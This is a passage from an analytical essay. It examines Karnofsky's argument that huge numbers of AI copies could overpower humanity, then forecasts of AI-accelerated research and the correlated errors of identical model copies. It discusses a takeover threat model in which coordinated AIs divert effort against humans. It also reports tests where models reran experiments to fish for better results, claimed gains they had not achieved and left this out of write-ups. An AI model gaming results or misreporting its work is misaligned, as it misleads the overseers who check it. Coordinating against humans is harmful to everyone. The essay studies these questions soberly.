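| A tenth of the computing power available | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| Both changes together | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| Cotra's central estimates | 10³⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 trillion |

A compute requirement of 10¹⁵ is plausible, since it is roughly the central estimate in Cotra's report. With both changes, the copies amount to less than 0.1% of the working-age population, and their number would have to grow about a thousandfold under premise 3 to reach the billions.

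The 10³⁵ operations in the last row are the report's median for training, as the forecaster Tom Davidson gives it in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates. An AI that is harder to build produces a much larger population in this row because nobody can train it without enough chips, and those chips can then run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky notes that the central estimates would strengthen his point, although the AI would arrive later. The size of the population depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute, so neither figure is much use without the other.

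The number of years of work also differs from the number of copies running at once. *Counting AGIs* gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. Chips that performed 10³⁰ operations in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once, so his figure is conservative in this respect.

People have a very low ratio of training computation to running computation. Suppose an AI learned its trade as a person does, by running for twenty years at the speed at which it would later work. The computing power used to train it could then run one copy for another twenty years, or twenty copies for one year. Premise 1 allows such a system, but premise 2 rules it out by assuming that AI will need far more computing power to learn than a person's upbringing suggests. That is a reasonable assumption about current methods. But if a developer found a way to train AI as efficiently as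 people learn, it could run only a small number of copies of its first human-level system on the training hardware, and a larger population would need many more chips than training did. The ratio would also shrink if each copy had to keep training on the job to stay useful.

### What an extra copy costs

One loaded model can serve many sessions at once, so running another copy doesn't require another machine and can add little computing time. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the effect for Kimi K2.6, a model anyone can download, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, the chips must read about 500 gigabytes of weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but a single read serves every session on the rack. Over a thousand-token answer, reading the weights takes about 0.87 seconds, and each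 additional session adds only about half a millisecond, to read its own stored text. In this idealised calculation, 870 sessions take only about 50% longer than one. Beyond that number, the speed of the chips' arithmetic becomes the limit, and every new session slows down the rest.

The example assumes that each session starts with 8,000 tokens of text. With 25,000 tokens, the number of sessions that can run before they start to slow each other down falls from about 870 to 130. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia chips of this generation sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token histories, but only 500 million with 128,000-token ones. A good remote worker remembers months of correspondence, which is closer to the longer histories. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations a second doesn't account for how much each copy has to remember, and by Epoch AI's estimates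 that alone could change the population fortyfold.

### The 2022 inputs against current estimates

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's 10³⁰. At the rate of computation he assumes for running a system, that many operations would be enough for only about 160,000 years of work. But the computing power used in training has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. *Counting AGIs* includes a projection, allowing for limits on electricity and data, in which the largest feasible run passes 10³⁰ operations in 2034. Karnofsky's figure for 2036 therefore still looks reasonable.

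Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run such a system, 10¹⁴ operations per second, has held up too, at least for some work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and that it typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a programmer an hour. These figures imply between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations for each second of human work, which puts Karnofsky's estimate near the top of the range. However, the model could do these tasks, and a system able to do everything a remote worker does might need much more computation.

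The number of human workers that a given amount of computing power can match depends heavily on how a worker is defined. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI was running the equivalent of 80 million workers. Defining a worker by the tokens needed to complete eight hours of programming tasks lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Defining a worker by the computing power a human brain is thought to use lowers it to about 100,000. Epoch combined the two token-based methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It cautioned that GPT-5 could not replace 7 million employees, because models still could not do everything people do.

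More recent estimates cover chips that manufacturers have yet to deliver. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They counted agents, meaning model sessions that run continuously. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on the best current models. Since agents run through nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate their weekly hours with those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

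These numbers are close to Karnofsky's, but his 300 million copies belonged to a single developer, while Li and Bye counted chips for the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI computing power in 2025. A developer with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate could run roughly 3 to 17 million agents on the best models. That is still a huge workforce, and Karnofsky was writing about 2036, not 2027. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch estimated in May 2026, ten million agents would become 300 million in under three years. Li and Bye stress that they compare only hours and that the quality of agents' work varies.

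### When each copy thinks for longer

Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds to the cost of every run. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 used roughly three to thirty times as many tokens on an hour-long programming task as a person thinks in an hour. It still cost only $1 to $10 a task, compared with $50 to $100 for a programmer, but its price per token alone would have been a misleading guide to that cost.

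In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that rapid growth in spending on inference, or running trained models, would reduce the impact of the first human-level models because the chips that trained a model would run fewer copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated in 2024 that those chips could run millions of copies. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing power, chips that could have run a million copies would run only ten thousand. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that the first human-level AI would also cost more. It might therefore be unaffordable, a possibility that Grace raised in 2015. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), which covers Ord's later essays, reports his finding that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from spending more each time a model runs.

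In the formula, longer reasoning raises r without changing T, so it directly lowers the ratio on which premise 2 depends. It affects premise 3 much less, because the hardware for running models is improving quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reported that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Karnofsky's method, which divides one count of operations by another, would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

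### The limit on computing power and the reply from falling costs

Copies need chips, and competition for those chips could limit how many copies can run. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold, though it called its estimates highly uncertain. If that continues, the price of using large models will rise. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. A population of copies trying to grow from millions to billions by buying more computing power would have to outbid everyone else who uses AI, and factories could not produce several years' worth of chips at once, however much it paid.

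The usual reply is that the same work keeps getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. Suppose the first human-level system costs ten times the wage of the person it replaces. At that rate, its cost would fall to that wage in about eleven months, or in a little under two years if it started at a hundred times the wage.

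The reply is good but incomplete. Epoch measured prices on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and whole jobs may not follow the same trend. Cheaper tokens also attract new uses, so a fall in price does not free a matching number of chips. Even so, the objection seems to imply a delay of a few years at most before a large population of copies is possible. The delay matters for Karnofsky's scenario, in which several hundred million copies are possible as soon as the first human-level system exists. If a developer starts with ten thousand expensive copies instead, governments and competitors have some time to see what the system does before it becomes numerous. The delay makes little difference to whether AI could ever outnumber human workers.

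### What the comparison with people leaves unstated

Karnofsky writes that whoever built the system "could use" the training computers to run copies. That is physically possible, but he leaves out what those computers would otherwise be doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and divided them between research and serving about a billion users. OpenAI could have run copies on all of them only by stopping development of its next model and cutting off its customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that an AI laboratory might do best to run no digital researchers if their ideas were only as good as those of its best staff, because they would use computing power that its experiments need.

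One answer is that customers will pay for the copies, which is roughly what Karnofsky expects. But then the copies must use their computing power for the customers' work. An AI claims handler that devoted half of its tokens to overthrowing humanity would process half as many claims, and the insurer might well investigate. Karnofsky could reply that the copies would need to divert far less than half. One per cent of the effort of 300 million copies equals the full-time effort of 3 million. So his argument can work without free computing power, but fewer copies would be available for a takeover than the total number running.

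It is also unclear whether each new copy adds as much as one more person would. Karnofsky suggests that the copies might have the skills of scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders, who use mathematics to find profitable trades. One extra trader of this kind may earn a fortune, but a hundred million of them, all trained identically, would chase the same opportunities and compete away most of the profit. Li and Bye raise a similar doubt about the whole economy, where demand may not grow fast enough to employ all the agents that the chips can run. Some work is also hard to divide. In a July 2026 report that Epoch AI summarises, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if nobody could split up their work and combine the results. Counting copies as separate people ignores these limits, as well as the mistakes that copies of one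 model are likely to share.

But copies may also be worth more than the same number of people. They can work around the clock, and Epoch AI notes that if they learned from their work and shared the results, they could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. They would have a clear advantage in tasks that divide easily, such as searching millions of computer systems for security holes. Premise 3 therefore depends on the assumption of equal value, because the copies must earn enough to multiply, but the assumption matters less where each copy can attack a separate target.

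Karnofsky introduces the third assumption through a comparison. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. If we should worry about them, he says, we should also worry about a large set of AIs without bodies. He stipulates that the humans are hostile, but describes the AIs only by their numbers and skills. This omission doesn't weaken the argument itself, because premise 4 supplies the hostile purpose. But Karnofsky also says that anyone who accepts the conclusion should already be worried about AI with the wrong goals, before any analysis of how or why it might form them. That claim goes further than the argument, because a reader can agree that such an attack would succeed and still think it very unlikely.

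Karnofsky's answer to people who expect a balance of power among AI systems owned by different companies and governments depends just as much on a common purpose. If AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, he writes, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." Adding up all the AIs makes sense only if they are on the same side. Copies of the same model might be, since their shared training probably gives them similar dispositions. But similar dispositions can also set copies against each other. If every copy is disposed to seek the best deal for its own client, two copies negotiating over the same house for different clients have conflicting goals.

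## Human-level researchers and forecasts of faster AI progress

Karnofsky's copies are dangerous only if they share a hostile purpose. Many forecasts depend only on the much weaker assumption that such copies do research on AI.

Premise 1: An AI company builds a system that does AI research as well as its human researchers do.

Premise 2: The company can run the system in large numbers, and each copy works much faster than a person.

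Premise 3: More research labour means faster progress.

Conclusion: AI progress accelerates sharply soon after the company builds the system.

The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965, but he imagined a machine that far surpassed every human mind. The newer version allows skill to stay at human level and relies on premise 2, instead of superhuman ability, for faster progress. It needs premise 2 because a single human-level AI researcher would help a company about as much as one more human researcher.

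The conclusion is often called an intelligence explosion, because the faster progress yields better AI researchers, who speed up progress again. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same feedback loop but adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### Whether numbers and speed belong to the milestone

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes premise 2 in the definition of its first milestone, the superhuman coder. A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing power could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks in AI research thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. Copyability and speed are therefore not hidden assumptions here, since the definition gives numbers for both. The definition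 covers coding but not choosing what to work on. *AI 2027* forecasts that such a coder would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold, although thirty times the agents at thirty times the speed amounts to nine hundred times the coding labour.

A demanding definition makes the milestone harder to date. According to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the scenario extrapolated METR's "time horizon". METR is a research group that tests what AI systems can do, and its time horizon is the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Even if a system reached a horizon of several months, a forecaster would need separate estimates of cost and speed to work out how many agents the company could afford to run.

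Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) takes an automated AI researcher or engineer as its milestone. Aschenbrenner extends the growth of computing power and efficiency until such a system seems likely, then argues that the company could run millions of copies, soon at more than ten times human speed. Google DeepMind's 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* makes a similar argument. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of it, the report starts from a thousand human-level systems and multiplies their number by ten every year, reaching a hundred million after five years. If these systems shared what they knew and thought a hundred times faster than people, they would together amount to a superintelligence even if no individual system improved.

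Both authors state the assumptions they are adding, so neither has made a mistake so far. Mistakes usually start when someone else reuses the date. A reader who hears that AI will match human researchers by 2028, and concludes that progress will accelerate sharply in 2028, has assumed that skill, low cost and speed all arrive together. Grace's distinction between human-level AI at any price and human-level AI at the price of human labor applies here.

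### Diminishing returns to extra researchers

Premise 3 doesn't say how much faster progress becomes. A common way to fill this in is to suppose that

pace of progress ∝ L^λ,

where L is the amount of research labour and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster. At λ = 0.5 they make it about 32 times faster, and at λ = 0.3 only 8 times. To speed progress up tenfold, a company would need a hundred times the labour in the first case and more than two thousand times in the second.

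There are good reasons to expect λ to be well below 1. Researchers duplicate each other's work, which growth economists call stepping on toes, and they spend time explaining results to one another. Some steps also cannot begin before others finish. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* adds that some contributions are much deeper than others. Its main example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, people contributed a new training method, Muon, that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Four recent improvements are credited to AI systems. In another task, an AI method made a piece of chip software more than 15% faster than the best human versions, and the experts who had set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". A very large workforce that mostly makes improvements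 of this kind could run out of them quickly.

But the estimates of λ that people apply to AI come from human research and may partly reflect human traits. When a field expands a thousandfold, it has to hire less able people, whereas every copy of a good AI researcher is as good as the original. Copies can also read each other's notes in seconds and don't compete for promotion. These are reasons to expect a higher λ for AI than for people, but identically trained copies may keep having the same ideas, which would lower it.

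Making researchers faster is less subject to diminishing returns than adding more of them, because a faster researcher doesn't have to divide the work with others. Suppose a company gets thirty times as many researchers, each thirty times faster, and λ is 0.5. If speed counts as extra researchers, labour is 900 times greater and progress is 30 times faster. If speed multiplies the pace directly and only adding researchers has diminishing returns, progress is 30 × √30, or about 164, times faster. The phrase "the equivalent of 900 researchers" doesn't distinguish between these cases, though their rates of progress differ by a factor of more than five.

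Better data may have contributed more to AI progress than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance twelvefold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. If it holds up, the picture of a million AI researchers inventing cleverer algorithms is somewhat misleading. Copies of an AI could easily divide the work of filtering and cleaning text, which would help the argument for faster progress. But more copies would not increase the number of human experts available to write new material.

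### The limit from experiments

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens, which requires chips. If a company gains a million researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function in which labour L and computing power K are both inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, research output is

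Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/K).

If L and K both start at 1, Y is also 1. If labour then grows tenfold while computing power stays fixed, Y becomes 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and Y approaches 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, so even an unlimited number of researchers would only double output.

The table compares this with the earlier formula. All the figures show how many times faster research goes while computing power stays fixed.

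| Research labour | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 times as much | 32 | 8 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 2 | 16 |

There is a ceiling for any σ below 1, but the last row shows that it rises from 2 to 16 when σ goes from 0.5 to 0.8. Raising labour's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 would also lift the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 2 to 10. Nobody has a reliable figure for σ or the weights, partly because AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed.

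People who expect a sharp acceleration reply that better researchers could get more experiments out of a fixed supply of chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, stop hopeless runs after an hour and catch bugs that would have wasted a week. Every improvement in efficiency also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. Sceptics answer that some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so somebody eventually has to do a large run. Both are right about some experiments, though I would guess about different ones, and σ is supposed to capture the balance between them. The case for a ceiling is weaker over several years, because companies keep buying chips.

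An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so one large increase is not enough. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose its growth rate is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β, where β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many copies on the same chips, then L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Suppose λ is 0.5. Premise 3 is true whether β is 0.3 or 0.7, but the two values lead to different outcomes. With β at 0.3, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes further growth about 1.6 times faster. With β at 0.7, the same gain makes growth about 1.6 times slower, so there is no explosion.

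### What a researcher learns at work

An AI stipulated to be "as good as our researchers" may be meant to match them only on a set of written tasks, but readers are likely to assume it also has the knowledge researchers gain on the job, little of which appears in papers. For example, a researcher in her third year at an AI company knows that a colleague tried a clever new idea last spring and that it failed on large models. She also knows which of the team's tests give misleading results and whom to ask about a crashed run.

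Of all human traits, the ability to learn on the job is the easiest to take for granted in this argument. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so apart from any notes it keeps and rereads, it starts its hundredth project knowing only what it knew at the start of its first. This hardly matters if the stipulation covers tasks of a few hours, but a system that doesn't learn over the course of a year can't meet a stipulation that covers a year-long research programme.

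The argument still holds if a copy that never learns does half as much useful work as an experienced person. A thousand copies then equal five hundred people, and at λ = 0.5 progress is 22 times faster instead of 32. The argument is much weaker if newcomers cannot do some part of the job at all, because extra copies don't help with that part. If that part takes up a tenth of the time in every project, and people still have to do it at their usual speed, automating the rest cannot make projects more than ten times faster.

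A defender can point out that companies already supply models with long records of earlier work and release retrained versions every few weeks. All the copies can share such records, which probably pass on facts and procedures, but it is less clear that they can pass on judgement about which problem is worth a month of effort.

Researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. AISI reported in November 2026 that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in AI research and tries to separate out those that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. It argues that fine-tuning a small model is very different from running five projects at once in a million lines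 of code with no clear criterion of success. The benchmarks used to measure the time horizon are mostly closer to fine-tuning a small model.

The task list can also lead forecasters to expect faster progress later than it arrives. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, for example, but AI researchers might not need to. Epoch AI notes that future systems could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. Someone who waits for every task on the list to be automated ignores the non-human traits that might make some of those tasks unnecessary.

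### Tests of AI researchers in 2026

The most direct test of premise 1 is to give an AI system a research problem and see what it discovers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such a test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

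On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated near-identical training runs so that chance would make a weak method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

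This matters for premise 3 as well as premise 1. If people have to check every result, a thousand AI researchers produce a thousand reports for the same few people to check, and the labour of checking may then limit progress.

Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised, and this undercuts the result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the same method and gave up after several discouraging experiments. It knew the right idea but did not recognise that the idea was worth more work. The test covers a single invention and measures whether AI can do a whole project alone, so a model could fail it and still save human researchers a great deal of time.

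*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from tests based on two unpublished papers. AI agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but the pattern of good engineering and poor research fits what Owen's interviewees expected in 2024.

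### Evidence on the pace of progress

AI could also speed up research by helping people, long before it replaces them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes controlled trials in which AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers, while later models appeared to speed them up. METR cautions that its trial method has since run into problems. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration.

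This combination is unsurprising given the formulas. If AI doubled every researcher's labour, progress would be 41% faster at λ = 0.5, and 33% faster at σ = 0.5 with computing power fixed. A gain of that size would be hard to detect in a year of noisy results.

Google DeepMind may be an example. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief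 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can be reconciled. In the November article, self-improvement means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI doing the research alone. The article also connects self-improvement with a faster launch schedule, but releasing models more often need not increase the progress made each year. If improvements keep getting harder, AI could be doing a large share of the work while the pace of progress stays the same. In any case, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

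OpenAI's figures look far more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

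*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers thirteen models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times faster, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

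But the sevenfold figure is large partly because the earlier rate was very low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president had described its March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, accumulated human work explains the jump, and AI systems need not have contributed much to the research. I find this explanation simpler, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

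Some evidence suggests that AI is doing a growing share of the work. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, cites OpenAI's figure that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. It adds that Codex, the company's coding agent, contributed to insights about training. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of such advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. But we can't tell from the perplexity record who or what made the advances behind it.

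Log-perplexity also doesn't measure research ability. It covers only the first stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. A model may also predict OpenAI's code better and still lack information about why a team abandoned an approach.

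The broader capability measures show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use several tokens of output. If so, skill at predicting one token would not translate directly into skill at a long task.

Those measures have sped up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, with models that reason at length improving two to three times faster than other models. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and many people attributed this to AI's help with research. But the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement had risen by about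 the same factor in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it, and that Anthropic's rose only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale training in reasoning, then AI's help with research isn't needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration. A second acceleration at a company that had already adopted this training would be much harder to explain this way.

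## When many copies replace many people: shared errors

Identically trained copies would slow down a research programme if they kept having the same ideas. Copies that assess insurance claims or read X-rays are likely to share mistakes as well as ideas, and a common argument for deploying them doesn't account for this.

Premise 1: An AI system errs no more often than a human professional.

Premise 2: Replacing a professional with something that errs no more often adds no risk.

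Conclusion: A hospital, bank or insurer can replace all its professionals with the system and add no risk.

Premise 2 is reasonable for a single replacement. A hospital that swaps one of its forty radiologists for software still has thirty-nine people who tend to miss different things. If the software replaces all forty, the average number of missed tumours may stay the same, but the other copies will probably miss whatever one copy misses. The argument accounts for the average but not for the fact that one system has replaced forty different people. Mistakes that tend to occur together because the systems making them are alike are called correlated errors. They make second opinions less useful, and a great many can occur at once.

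### Three readers and one scan

Suppose three radiologists read every scan and the hospital goes with the majority. Each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

Taking a vote therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With three identical copies of an AI system, whenever one is wrong they all are, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Premise 1 is still true, since each copy errs as often as each radiologist did, but the hospital now makes more than three times as many mistakes. If the hospital had always relied on a single reading, the same change would not have raised its error rate.

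Two runs of the same language model differ slightly because developers usually have the model choose its words partly at random. But Kelly and colleagues found that a model's errors tend to recur from one run to the next, so rerunning the model is a poor substitute for asking another person.

### A thousand decisions

An insurer makes N = 1,000 decisions a day, and each has a probability p = 0.05 of being wrong. The average is 50 wrong decisions a day, whatever the correlation. The variation around that average depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors in any two decisions:

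standard deviation = √( Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ).

This follows from scoring each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of one score is p(1 − p), or 0.0475. If errors are independent, the variances add up to 47.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 7. If errors are correlated, every pair of decisions also adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Counting each pair in both orders, there are 999,000 covariances and only 1,000 variances, so even with a weak correlation the covariances can make up most of the total. With ρ at 0.1, the term in square brackets is 100.9 and the standard deviation is about 69.

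| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that one decision is wrong if another is | Standard deviation | Independent decisions with the same relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 23 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 69 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 120 | 3 |
| 1 | 100% | 218 | 1 |

The last column is N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the share of wrong decisions is as hard to predict as if the insurer had made only ten independent decisions. For instance, it might make about 34 mistakes on nineteen days out of twenty and about 350 on the twentieth. A complaints team that can correct a hundred mistakes a day would keep up if errors were independent, but with correlated errors it would fall far behind on the twentieth day, even though the yearly total is the same.

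Running identical copies doesn't produce this pattern by itself. If a system misreads 5% of claims and claims arrive in a random mix, the daily number of mistakes still has a standard deviation of about 7. Mistakes bunch together when the cases have something in common or the system changes. A system that misreads a clause about hail damage does little harm until a hailstorm brings in six hundred such claims in one morning. Four hundred human claims handlers facing the same storm would be unlikely to all misread the clause in the same way. A faulty update can also cause mistakes to bunch together, because it raises the error rate in every branch overnight.

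### How often different models make the same mistake

An organisation could try to regain independent opinions by using several different models, but this seems to help less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to another 12,032. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers wouldn't count as similarity. In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the best models may share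 more of their remaining mistakes.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this error agreement from joint failure, the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. Two independent readers who each err 10% of the time have a joint failure rate of 0.01 ÷ 0.19, or about 5%, while two identical readers have a rate of 100%. Joint failure ruins a second opinion, and error agreement makes things worse because someone who receives two different wrong answers at least knows that something is wrong.

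Shared errors also affect AI systems that check other AI systems. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered legal questions, and those that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Still, if their errors were independent, fifteen models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

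Models can also fail together because a question is hard. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this point about its results on three sets of questions about what follows from short texts. All 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions in the first set, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such question. In other cases the test is at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and traced some of the models' agreement to flaws in the test.

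Flawed tests don't seem to explain most of the shared error, however. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked fifteen small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. About 5.5% of the reference answers looked doubtful, but leaving them out changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. In three of four comparisons, averaging the models' estimates hardly reduced their bias, whereas it would have reduced independent biases almost fourfold.

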